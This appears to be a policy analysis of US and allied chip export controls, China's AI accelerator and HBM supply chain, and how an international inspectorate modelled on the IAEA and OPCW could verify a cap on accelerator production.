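| November 2026 | The US tightens the foundry rule and restricts remote access to chips | Foundries, packagers, data centres |

Until October 2022, the United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in chipmaking. With the export rules it issued that month, it began seeking the largest lead it could get and tried to stop China from making any logic chip at 14 or 16 nanometres or below.

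The January 2023 understanding was informal, and the three governments never published its terms. Each then wrote its own rules, which did not match.

The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 reversed the burden of proof. If a designer without US approval orders an advanced logic chip, the foundry must presume the chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the foundry can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves foundries and packagers fewer ways to overcome this presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires a licence for chips going to data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official notice, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents this licence requirement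 as closing a way around the limits on physical shipments.

The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Diffusion Rule was the closest any government had come to deciding how many accelerators each country could have. About four months after it was issued, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it, after protests from industry and allied governments.

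Another rule would extend the controls on listed companies to their affiliates, but the US government suspended it in November 2025 and has since prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). McGuire describes unlisted Huawei-affiliated fabs across the street from listed ones. A short list of firms can therefore miss many of the factories those firms use.

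### How American law reaches foreign companies

A government can usually give orders only to companies on its own territory. The United States claims wider authority under its foreign direct product rule, which can require an American export licence for a product made abroad if American technology, software or equipment went into making it.

The rule has two tests. The first is whether the product comes directly from listed American technology, or from a factory whose essential equipment does. The second is about the buyer or destination. A product that meets both tests falls under American law even if no American company handles it.

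In 2020 the United States used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. TSMC's fabs depend on machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so its wafers met the first test, and any order for Huawei met the second. A foreign company that ignores the rule risks fines and, more seriously, losing access to American tools, parts and software.

The December 2024 version for chipmaking equipment is broader. As McGuire explains, it covers a foreign tool that has any American content, even if that is only a single chip made with American equipment. Every modern tool contains such a chip, so a toolmaker could escape the rule only by removing American technology from its entire supply chain. But the rule exempts products from 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, home to the most important foreign toolmakers.

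The rule controls where a product may go but doesn't limit how many a factory may make, so it would help enforce a production cap mainly as a threat. Washington could threaten to cut off a foundry's supply of American parts if it exceeded its quota, but it would have to end the exemption to make the same threat to ASML.

Congress is now considering something close to that. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to adopt American controls on chipmaking tools, after which the United States would apply them unilaterally. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reported on 5 December that supporters were trying to add it to the annual defence bill and pass it before the holiday recess. *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (快科技, 2026) explained that the Act would affect DUV machines, and spare parts and repairs for machines already in China.

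European allies strongly object to the US bid to curb ASML's exports. Stanciuc (2026) reported the Dutch government's position in November in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own interest because Zeiss and Trumpf are German.

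China provides about a fifth of ASML's sales. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion is at risk, and JPMorgan estimates that the bill could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. A strict cap on accelerators would cost the chokepoint firms much more, because high-performance computing brings in about two-thirds of TSMC's revenue. But some of the European anger is about the United States setting the rules alone, which a negotiated cap would avoid.

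### Seven governments

The table lists the governments that could give direct orders to the main firms in each layer.

| Government | Main firms | What they supply |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC, ASE | Logic, packaging |
| South Korea | Samsung, SK Hynix | Logic, HBM, packaging |
| United States | Intel, Micron, Amkor, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Logic, HBM, packaging, tools |
| China | SMIC, Huawei, CXMT | Logic, HBM |
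| Netherlands | ASML | Lithography machines |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Nikon, photoresist makers | Tools, materials |
| Germany | Zeiss, Trumpf | Parts for EUV machines |

The first three governments could cap nearly all of today's production. A worldwide cap would also need China, so the minimum is four governments. To last for years, the cap would also need the Netherlands and Japan, because their companies could equip new factories in a country that refused to join. Germany is the seventh. It is the least necessary as long as the Dutch cooperate, because Zeiss and Trumpf matter here mainly as suppliers to ASML. Malaysia, Singapore and other countries with plants would have to admit inspectors, but the firms' home governments could issue most of the orders.

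The foreign direct product rule could reduce this number if the United States were willing to coerce its allies, but it couldn't replace China's consent. Washington has already cut off SMIC's most advanced fab from American technology, so it has little left to threaten SMIC with.

Even three friendly governments have been slow to agree. The Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's best DUV machines after the January 2023 understanding, but did not extend its controls to a wider range of DUV and measuring equipment until September 2024. That was almost two years after the American rules, and gaps remain.

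### EUV: the control that held

No Chinese company has bought an EUV machine. The ban has lasted seven years, through changes of government in both Washington and The Hague.

Several things besides ASML's monopoly have made the ban on exporting EUV machines to China easier to enforce. The Dutch government needs to watch only a few dozen sales a year. ASML's own engineers install each machine, so one that reached China by another route would be very hard to hide from the company and even harder to keep running without its help. The rule was also simple, since it covered every EUV machine and all of China.

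The controls have had a large effect on Chinese chips. According to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch does not expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade.

### DUV: a substitute that stayed on sale

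SMIC sold its first 7-nanometre chips in 2022. It makes them with immersion DUV machines, exposing the most detailed layers two, three or four times. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute estimate that this takes one and a half to two times as much machine time per wafer as TSMC needs with EUV. They cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 per cent.

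A commercial foundry would avoid those costs, but a government that can't buy EUV machines may accept them. Chinese companies bought 15 to 20 immersion machines a year from ASML in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 they bought about 90, which was 70 per cent of the immersion machines ASML sold.

At their rated speed, those 90 machines could print nearly 1.9 million 7-nanometre wafers a year. Each machine can make about 2.4 million exposures a year, for a total of 216 million, and each wafer would need 116 exposures if it had 80 lithography steps and 12 of them took four exposures each. Real output would be much lower because machines stop for repairs and Chinese fabs use many of them for older chips. Still, SemiAnalysis puts SMIC's entire capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, or 720,000 a year. The machines bought in one year could support that capacity even at less than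 half their rated speed.

Most of these sales were legal. American toolmakers could not sell anything to certain Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell them many types of machine. McGuire cites a congressional investigation that found the two companies' revenue from such restricted customers more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by half. European rules allowed sales that the American rules were meant to prevent, though the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, may be right to insist that European controls have no leaks.

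US and allied controls also differ widely on repairs. The United States stopped its citizens from servicing equipment at advanced Chinese fabs in 2022, while allied firms kept staff on site. Immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and McGuire thinks China probably could not keep them running without ASML. If so, the allies could still reduce China's existing production by ending this servicing. Nobody has tested this, and Chinese engineers have had years to watch how the work is done.

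The flow of chipmaking tools into China is hard to follow in trade statistics. KrASIA reported that China's direct imports of American chipmaking tools fell by more than 34 per cent in 2025, to about $2 billion, yet Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA each made more than 30 per cent of their sales there. Many of their machines now arrive through Southeast Asia. An inspectorate that relied on customs records would have to trace machines by manufacturer as well as by country of export.

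### TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. According to Epoch AI, Huawei still obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers in 2024 by ordering through another company. Huawei allegedly received more than 2 million dies, according to reports.

These figures are roughly consistent. Assuming a wafer cost $10,000, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. Each wafer fits about 80 dies of the size used in Huawei's Ascend 910C, or 4 million in all, so 2 million good dies would imply a yield of about half. Each 910C uses two dies, so 2 million would be enough for a million accelerators, before packaging losses. Huawei made only 800,000 Ascends of all kinds in 2025.

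Analysts found the evidence by taking finished products apart. A teardown of the 910C showed logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. In October 2025 China put TechInsights, a company that does such teardowns, on its unreliable entity list.

This failure casts some doubt on the idea that a short list of firms is enough. TSMC dominates advanced logic chip production and was already refusing to supply Huawei, but it could not tell who its customer was buying for. The foundry due diligence rule is meant to fix this, but it relies on companies to investigate their own customers.

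A cap would require less of the foundry than export controls do. If every accelerator die counted against a quota, a buyer would gain nothing by ordering under a false name. The foundry would still need to know which dies were for accelerators, but it could learn much of that from the design, which it has to see to make the chip.

### HBM: a rule with a long warning

All three HBM makers came under the December 2024 rule, but Chinese companies had months to prepare. Epoch AI estimates that these companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the rule took effect. That was enough for one to two million Huawei Ascend chips. The company built most of its 2025 accelerators with this memory and was expected to use up the rest in 2026.

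The main lesson for a cap is that buyers could stockpile HBM while negotiators discussed a limit. A cap could deal with this by counting stocks as well as new production, or by applying from a date before its announcement. Neither would be easy once the HBM was in warehouses in a country that had not agreed to inspections.

The number of suppliers does not explain these results very well. ASML was the only seller of EUV machines and TSMC was nearly the only maker of the best dies, yet the control on EUV machines held and the one on dies failed. EUV machines were easier to control because each one was large and easy to trace and needed its maker's help for years. Dies and memory stacks are small, ship in millions, and work without their maker's help.

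### The supply chain in China

Behind the controls, China has been building its own version of every layer.

SMIC makes most of China's advanced logic chips. SemiAnalysis estimated its capacity for these chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own fabs and working with SMIC on the manufacturing process. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei's new fabs could eventually make more than SMIC's comparable lines.

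SMIC makes enough wafers for many more accelerators than Huawei can finish. The Ascend 950, this year's main design, uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Huawei made them smaller than the 910C's, probably to get more good dies from each wafer. Roughly 140 fit on a wafer, enough for 14 accelerators even at a yield of 20 per cent. At that yield, a little over a million accelerators would need about 75,000 wafers, or a tenth of SMIC's yearly capacity. But SMIC is slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished package, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. If SMIC started no more accelerator wafers from tomorrow, Huawei could still receive chips until next summer.

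Memory is the scarcest input. Two companies make HBM in China: CXMT and, on a much smaller scale, XMC, a subsidiary of the memory maker YMTC. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. The 2026 figure is about 7 per cent of the capacity that the three makers outside China should have by then. CXMT's share of usable HBM is much lower because its yields are worse. Epoch estimates that Nvidia gets 73 times as much usable HBM this year as Huawei gets from Chinese makers.

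Chinese HBM output may be even lower than that. Downing (2026) wrote in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM but had not named the source. Prices also suggest a shortage. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent within two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), and that its competitor Cambricon planned a rise of 20 to 30 per cent.

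Packaging is one of China's strengths. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have done this work for foreign companies for decades. They can still import much of the equipment for the newest methods, because the controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding chips together. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one such tool, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter.

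Toolmaking is China's weakest layer. Chinese companies had 3.2 per cent of the world market for chipmaking equipment in 2023 and 14 per cent of their home market. McGuire estimates that a fab with only Chinese tools could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004. Chinese toolmakers have made progress since then. Naura introduced a die-bonding machine in March 2026, and SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion DUV machine. But a single missing tool can hold back a production line, so toolmakers' overall sales are a poor guide to when China will be able to equip an advanced fab alone. A working Chinese EUV machine is probably still some years away.

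### Chinese output in 2026

Epoch AI's middle estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. The table divides them by memory source and gives each group's computing power, calculated from Epoch's ratings.

| Model | Memory | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
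| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Foreign HBM accounts for a third of the accelerators and 43 per cent of the computing power. Without it or a substitute, Huawei would have made about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch admits that the smuggling estimates are very uncertain. If Downing is right about Chinese HBM, the 240,000 in the third row is too high.

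Half of the accelerators have no HBM. The 950PR uses slower memory that CXMT can make in quantity, and Huawei sells the chip for processing prompts, where memory speed matters less. A cap on HBM alone would encourage this substitution, and Huawei had the chip in mass production little more than a year after the HBM rule.

Nvidia should make 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but supply less than 4 per cent as much computing power, or at most 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch's estimates. The American Enterprise Institute gives a lower figure, 1 to 2 per cent of the American-led industry's capacity.

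Estimating China's share of the world total requires two more assumptions. Epoch puts Huawei at about 80 per cent of Chinese AI chip production by computing power, which would bring China's total to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's share of world output is less certain. Akimitsu gives the largest firm's share in 2025 as 86 per cent. The world total would be about 27 million H100-equivalents if Nvidia's share were 86 per cent, and 38 million if it were 60 per cent. China's share is then between 3 and 4 per cent. The share is higher by number of accelerators, since Huawei's 1.5 million would be 6 per cent of the 26 million that DIGITIMES forecasts for the world in 2027, and a larger percentage of this year's smaller total.

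China's three or four per cent share of the world's new AI computing power is nearly negligible for a policy of denial, but it would matter more under a cap that China did not join. If every other country cut production to a tenth of its 2026 level and China did not cut its own, China would make about a quarter of the world's new AI computing power, or all of it if the others stopped completely.

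China's output would probably not stay at that level either. Epoch expects Huawei to make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 from Chinese HBM alone, while Nvidia could make nearly a hundred million. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. It would still be far behind Nvidia, but would be making between half and three-quarters of Nvidia's total output this year. If a cap froze the rest of the world at 2026 levels, Chinese production might not seriously undermine it until about the end of the decade.

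### How many Chinese firms to add

A worldwide count has to include at least four Chinese companies: SMIC and Huawei for logic chips, and CXMT and XMC for memory. Because Huawei has its own fabs, a global cap on logic chips must cover five foundry companies (TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC and Huawei).

Covering only the two memory makers would not be enough, because of the 950PR. A limit on logic would work better, since every accelerator needs a logic die whatever memory it uses. But SMIC and Huawei have far more wafers than their accelerators now need, so inspectors would have to check what those wafers were used to make.

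A more cautious count would reach eight firms by adding the three packagers and Huali, a foundry that McGuire describes as developing a 7-nanometre process. It could also include SwaySure and Fujian Jinhua if they start making HBM, which Epoch expects by 2030. Chinese toolmakers would matter only for a cap lasting many years, mainly because they could equip new fabs.

All eight companies answer to the Chinese government, so their number matters less than it would elsewhere. American Affairs, a US policy journal, identifies Vice-Premier Ding as the most senior official overseeing China's semiconductor policy. If Beijing agreed to a cap, it could probably make all eight comply. If it refused, they would behave much like the single pooled holdout in the worst case, with SMIC's wafers going to whichever firms had memory.

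### Slower progress or faster independence

Supporters of the controls point to China's lag in chip technology. McGuire calculates that China was two generations behind the leading foundries in 2019 and three in 2025, or five counting only processes that China can run without capacity limits. Huawei's best accelerator had about a fifth of the processing power of the best American one in 2025, and that share will fall to 4 per cent by the end of 2027 if both makers follow their published plans. The Council on Foreign Relations, where McGuire works, argues that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own chipmakers could supply until 2028 or 2029.

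Part of that gap would have opened even without the controls. Nvidia has improved its chips so quickly that a Chinese company progressing at a normal speed would also have fallen behind. The evidence about process technology is more convincing, because SMIC has been making 7-nanometre-class chips since 2022 and has found the next step so hard because it lacks EUV machines.

Critics argue that the controls gave China a reason to make the chips and chipmaking tools it used to buy. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) observes that the controls coincided with faster Chinese chip production. ASML says that a blockade would speed up Chinese toolmaking, and members of the Dutch parliament have told Congress that the MATCH Act could undermine the lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink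 MATCH Act* (2026). ASML has an interest in avoiding a blockade, but it also knows its Chinese customers better than most.

Sales within China support this view. Epoch AI reported that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia, at least on paper, as the country's largest source of new AI computing power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to zero. Some analysts expect domestic chips to supply 90 per cent of that market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. With foreign competitors largely gone, Chinese designers can sell everything they make, at rising prices, and spend the money on the next generation of chips.

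The timing alone can't show that the controls caused this, because China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and was already paying for one. The disagreement is about what China would have built if it had been free to buy EUV machines and Nvidia's best chips. With EUV, SMIC would almost certainly be making better chips today. But it might also have fewer customers if Nvidia's best chips were available, since Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia when they can.

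Both effects are probably real, but they matter differently for a cap than for a policy of denial. Denial succeeds if China stays far behind, even while Chinese output doubles. A cap depends on how many chips holdouts can make and how much they still need from complying firms. The number China can make has grown each year. It still needs foreign lithography machines and repairs, but it now has domestic suppliers for logic and packaging and the beginnings of one for HBM. Beijing would also enter any negotiation having spent heavily on an industry meant to keep foreign governments from limiting its supply of chips.

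## Nuclear and chemical inspections: regimes that watch many sites

A production cap would need inspectors to check what chip factories make, and two international bodies already do similar work in other industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that chemical plants do not make poison gas or its ingredients. Both cover far more sites than a chip inspectorate would.

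### Why the IAEA visits 1,300 places

The IAEA's system of declarations and inspections is called safeguards. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains that most countries have a comprehensive agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities. A government declares what material it has and where, and inspectors check the declaration. The list of sites is long because inspectors follow the material from enrichment plants to fuel factories, reactors and spent-fuel stores. It also includes "locations outside facilities", such as university laboratories, which hold small amounts.

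The IAEA counts nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount a country would need for a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. In 2023 it had 235,939 significant quantities under safeguards, at 1,367 facilities and other locations.

In 2024 the IAEA made more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 places and applied safeguards in 190 states. In 2025 it made slightly fewer checks, nearly 3,000 in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectors can't be at every site all the time, so they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. In 2025 the agency had nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

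IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to NEI Magazine. That is 10 or 11 days a site. The safeguards department had 848 staff that year, a regular budget of €162 million and €28 million in extra contributions. In total, it spent about €140,000 a site, including laboratories, satellite images and analysis in Vienna.

The workload is growing faster than the time inspectors spend in the field. Older figures from the American Nuclear Society give 212,814 significant quantities of nuclear material and 13,612 days in the field. By 2023, the amount of material had risen by 11 per cent and field days by about 3 per cent. The agency made up some of the difference with equipment, increasing the number of facilities it monitored remotely from 137 to 165. Even so, Massimo Aparo, the head of its safeguards department, describes the setting as more "financially strained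 than ever before" (Madden 2026, *Viewpoint*).

### Why the OPCW inspects a sample

Many chemicals used in weapons are also used in pesticides, plastics or medicines. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty the OPCW enforces, therefore covers much of the ordinary chemical industry. It sorts the most relevant chemicals into three lists. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and closely related chemicals, Schedule 2 contains ingredients with limited commercial use, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk. The treaty also covers plants that make other organic chemicals, because their owners could convert some of them to making weapons.

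OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2017* (2018) lists 4,851 industrial sites open to inspection. OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) gives the same total and reports that 80 of the treaty's 193 member states had at least one site to declare. The 2025 inspection numbers below come from OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The last column is the 2017 number of sites divided by the 2025 number of inspections.

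| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2017 | Inspected in 2025 | Average gap between visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 27 | 11 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 189 | 42 | 49 | 4 years |
| Schedule 3 | 401 | 19 | 10 | 40 years |
| Other chemical plants | 4,234 | 169 | 130 | 33 years |
| Total | 4,851 | 241 | 200 | 24 years |

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections every year from 2014 to 2018. It plans 210 for 2026 and a return to 241 in 2027, but it warns that travel costs and poor security may prevent it from completing this year's programme.

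A plant in the largest group had about a 3 per cent chance of an inspection in 2025. If every plant in the group faced the same chance each year, a plant that cheated for ten years would have only a 27 per cent chance of being inspected even once. The threat of a visit may still deter some owners, but such infrequent inspections are a weak way to measure how much the industry produces.

The 241 inspections in 2017 took 3,139 inspector days, an average of 13 each. Inspectors took chemical samples during only ten of them. In 23 cases they recorded an issue that needed more attention.

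By contrast, the OPCW kept inspectors at plants that destroy chemical weapons whenever those plants were operating, with full access to watch the process and test what came out. Five such plants took 3,739 inspector days in 2017, more than the entire industry programme. That is about 750 days a plant, or two inspectors on site every day of the year. The danger of the material justified much of this effort, but the OPCW could not have done the same at 4,851 plants, which would have taken 3.6 million inspector days a year.

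### The same effort on 40 plants

About 28 of the logic, memory and packaging sites listed earlier are outside China. The eight Chinese firms in the more cautious count would add at least one site each. Forty is therefore a reasonable round number of plants for a worldwide inspectorate to cover, with a little room for growth.

At the IAEA's average of 11 days a site, inspecting 40 plants would take 440 days a year, which two full-time inspectors could manage. The OPCW's 3,139 industry inspection days would allow about 78 days per plant. The IAEA's 14,000 field days would allow 350, nearly enough to keep one inspector there every day. A government could choose to employ fewer inspectors, inspect each plant more closely, or do something in between.

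The difference matters most for short episodes of cheating. Suppose a plant breaks its quota for t days, and inspectors come one at a time, on random days, for a total of d inspector days a year. The chance that at least one inspector is there during the cheating is 1 − (1 − t/365)^d.

| Inspector days a year at each plant | Cheating lasts a week | Cheating lasts 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (IAEA average) | 19% | 61% |
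| 78 (OPCW industry days shared by 40 plants) | 78% | over 99% |
| 350 (IAEA days shared by 40 plants) | over 99% | over 99% |

An inspector who is present may still miss the cheating, so these figures are upper limits on the chance of detection. More days on site would also help inspectors notice cheating, because an inspector who lives near a plant learns its routines and has time to compare production records with what comes in and goes out.

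Fabs run day and night, so one resident inspector could not watch a fab continuously. Keeping one inspector on each of three shifts takes 1,095 inspector days a year. For 40 plants that is 43,800 days, about three times the 14,000 the IAEA uses worldwide. Cameras could cover some of the night work, and the IAEA's present stock would provide about 34 per plant. The largest sites would need more inspectors and cameras. If TSMC and its competitors build as planned and the number of plants reaches 60, 14,000 days would provide 233 per plant.

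Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. The IAEA's €190 million would come to about €4.8 million a plant. TSMC's latest $100 billion investment in Arizona works out at perhaps $25 billion for each new plant, so a year of inspections would be around 0.02 per cent of the cost of building one.

Finding the inspectors could take longer. Carrying out 14,000 days of inspections a year would take 64 inspectors working 220 days each. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a six-month introductory course that 11 new inspectors completed in the year to June 2025. At that rate, a new agency would need almost six years to train 64. It would probably have to hire engineers who had already worked in chip plants, and then make sure they did not favour former employers or pass on competitors' secrets.

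### The nuclear industry's own narrow points

Comparing 1,300 nuclear sites with 40 chip plants exaggerates the difference between the two industries. Making material for a bomb requires a plant that enriches uranium or one that reprocesses spent fuel to extract plutonium, and few countries have either. Most of the other sites under safeguards are much less sensitive.

The IAEA concentrates on sensitive sites. For each country, its analysts work out the possible routes to weapons material and estimate how long each would take. One route might be to divert fuel from a declared reactor and reprocess it at a secret plant. The agency sorts routes into those that would take up to two years, two to five years, and longer. It devotes more inspection to routes that are quick or that involve enrichment, reprocessing or material close to weapons grade. At Rokkasho in Japan, the IAEA helps run an on-site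 laboratory that analyses nuclear material samples.

Individual sites therefore differ widely from the average of 11 days. If, to use invented numbers, 50 sensitive sites received half of the IAEA's field days, they would get 140 days each and the other 1,317 would get about five. The 350 days available to each chip plant would then be two and a half times what a sensitive nuclear site receives, compared with 32 times the average for all sites.

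The comparison also mixes producers with users, since reactors use nuclear fuel much as data centres use accelerators. If chip inspectors had to track every accelerator to its final location, their list of sites would grow to include many data centres. The list stays near 40 only if the agreement limits production and leaves chip use to other rules. A cap on new chips can do that, whereas the IAEA has to keep checking nuclear material for years after a plant has produced it.

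Accelerators are easier to count than some nuclear materials because they are separate objects, so inspectors can count them exactly. A reprocessing plant handles plutonium in liquids and powders, and inspectors have to measure what goes in, what comes out and what stays in the pipes. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1 per cent, 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, could be missing without anyone knowing.

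For a packaging plant, the main uncertainty is how many chips fail. Suppose a plant starts 100,000 packages a month and 98 per cent work, but it reports that only 95 per cent do. It could hide 3,000 finished accelerators each month. Inspectors would need to see the 5,000 packages reported as failed as well as the good ones, and make sure that nobody presented the same scrap twice.

Nuclear inspectors have begun to automate this sort of check. The IAEA has received a device that measures the uranium in each cylinder at an enrichment plant without an inspector present. A packaging plant could use a similar device to count memory stacks, which would be much simpler because it would not have to measure radiation.

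A chip inspectorate would have a harder task than the IAEA in one respect, because it would need full access in the United States and China. The IAEA inspects only selected facilities in the five states that the nuclear treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons, which include both countries. The precedent for Taiwan is more encouraging. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, but the IAEA applies safeguards there and lists it separately from the 191 states with agreements.

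### Undeclared sites

Inspectors can spend many days at declared sites and still miss work a government does elsewhere. In Iran, the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations, which inspectors visited in 2019 and 2020. Rafael Grossi, who heads the agency, told member states in the June 2025 *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the locations had been part of a secret nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. He said that Iran had tried to clean up the sites and had not given credible answers. The IAEA still couldn't tell whether the uranium involved remained outside its control.

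A fourth location, Lavisan-Shian, had so little left to examine that the IAEA (2025) saw no value in going. Iran had already levelled it.

The programme at these places had ended more than a decade before the inspectors arrived. Environmental sampling could still find traces, but it could not recover the material. North Korea is a clearer failure. Grossi called its undeclared enrichment plants at Kangson and Yongbyon a serious concern, and the IAEA monitors them from outside the country.

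The IAEA has tried to close this gap with an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. At the end of 2024, 137 states with comprehensive agreements also had an additional protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still checking for anything undeclared. Even with the wider powers and decades of experience, the IAEA could give full assurance for only about two-fifths of the states where it worked.

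The OPCW has had similar trouble in Syria, which joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013. Since 2014 the organisation has identified 26 issues in Syria's declarations, and 19 remain open. They involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared. The OPCW now thinks that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme. Between March 2025 and March 2026 its teams visited 20 of them and found at least two that Syria may have to declare.

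These visits became possible after the Assad government fell, but the work has not been simple even with a cooperative government. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the old government told the OPCW of 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Poor security delayed the visit until January 2026, and when the team arrived the cylinders were gone, although the OPCW had asked Syria to leave them in place. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them in December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

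Syria's nuclear case ended better. *Syria, IAEA agree on steps to resolve outstanding safeguards issues* (Hadawe, 2026) reports that the new government and the IAEA agreed on practical steps in August 2026. By September, the agency had described the matter as resolved in its latest report, according to Radio Farda. In both cases, inspectors made progress because the government changed, after years in which their legal powers had achieved much less.

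With only a few chip plants on the list, inspectors would have more time to look for undeclared ones, but they could not be sure the list was complete. A uranium enrichment plant can fit in a tunnel. An advanced fab would be much harder to hide, but a small packaging line in an ordinary industrial building might be less conspicuous. Inspectors could look for such a line by checking where memory stacks and bare dies went after leaving the declared plants.

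### When a government refuses entry

Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran when the attacks began (IAEA, 2025).

Access since then has depended on politics and the wider conflict. Iran and the agency agreed on inspection procedures in September 2025, and the IAEA (2025) reported that November that Iran had since let inspectors into most of the undamaged facilities. In March 2026 the IAEA (2026) said that Iran had still not let it into the sites the attacks had hit or reported to it on them. By then renewed fighting had stopped all inspections. In June the IAEA (2026) told its board that inspectors had just returned to the power station at Bushehr, but to no other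 declared facility.

An interim agreement between the United States and Iran that month seemed to offer a way for inspectors to return. Grossi said it required inspections, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to allow them, according to Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*. By 13 November, inspectors had still not entered any of the sites bombed in June 2025. The IAEA did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to a confidential agency report from that day described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

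Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. If all of it was enriched to 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10 to 11 significant quantities. This is less than 0.005 per cent of all material under safeguards in 2023. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of such material within about a month, but by November it had been unable to check Iran's stockpile for 17 months.

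This dispute centres on only a handful of sites, and the IAEA has had more than enough inspectors for them, so having fewer sites to inspect would not have helped. The agency can report a refusal of access to its board and to the UN Security Council, but it can't force a state to let inspectors in.

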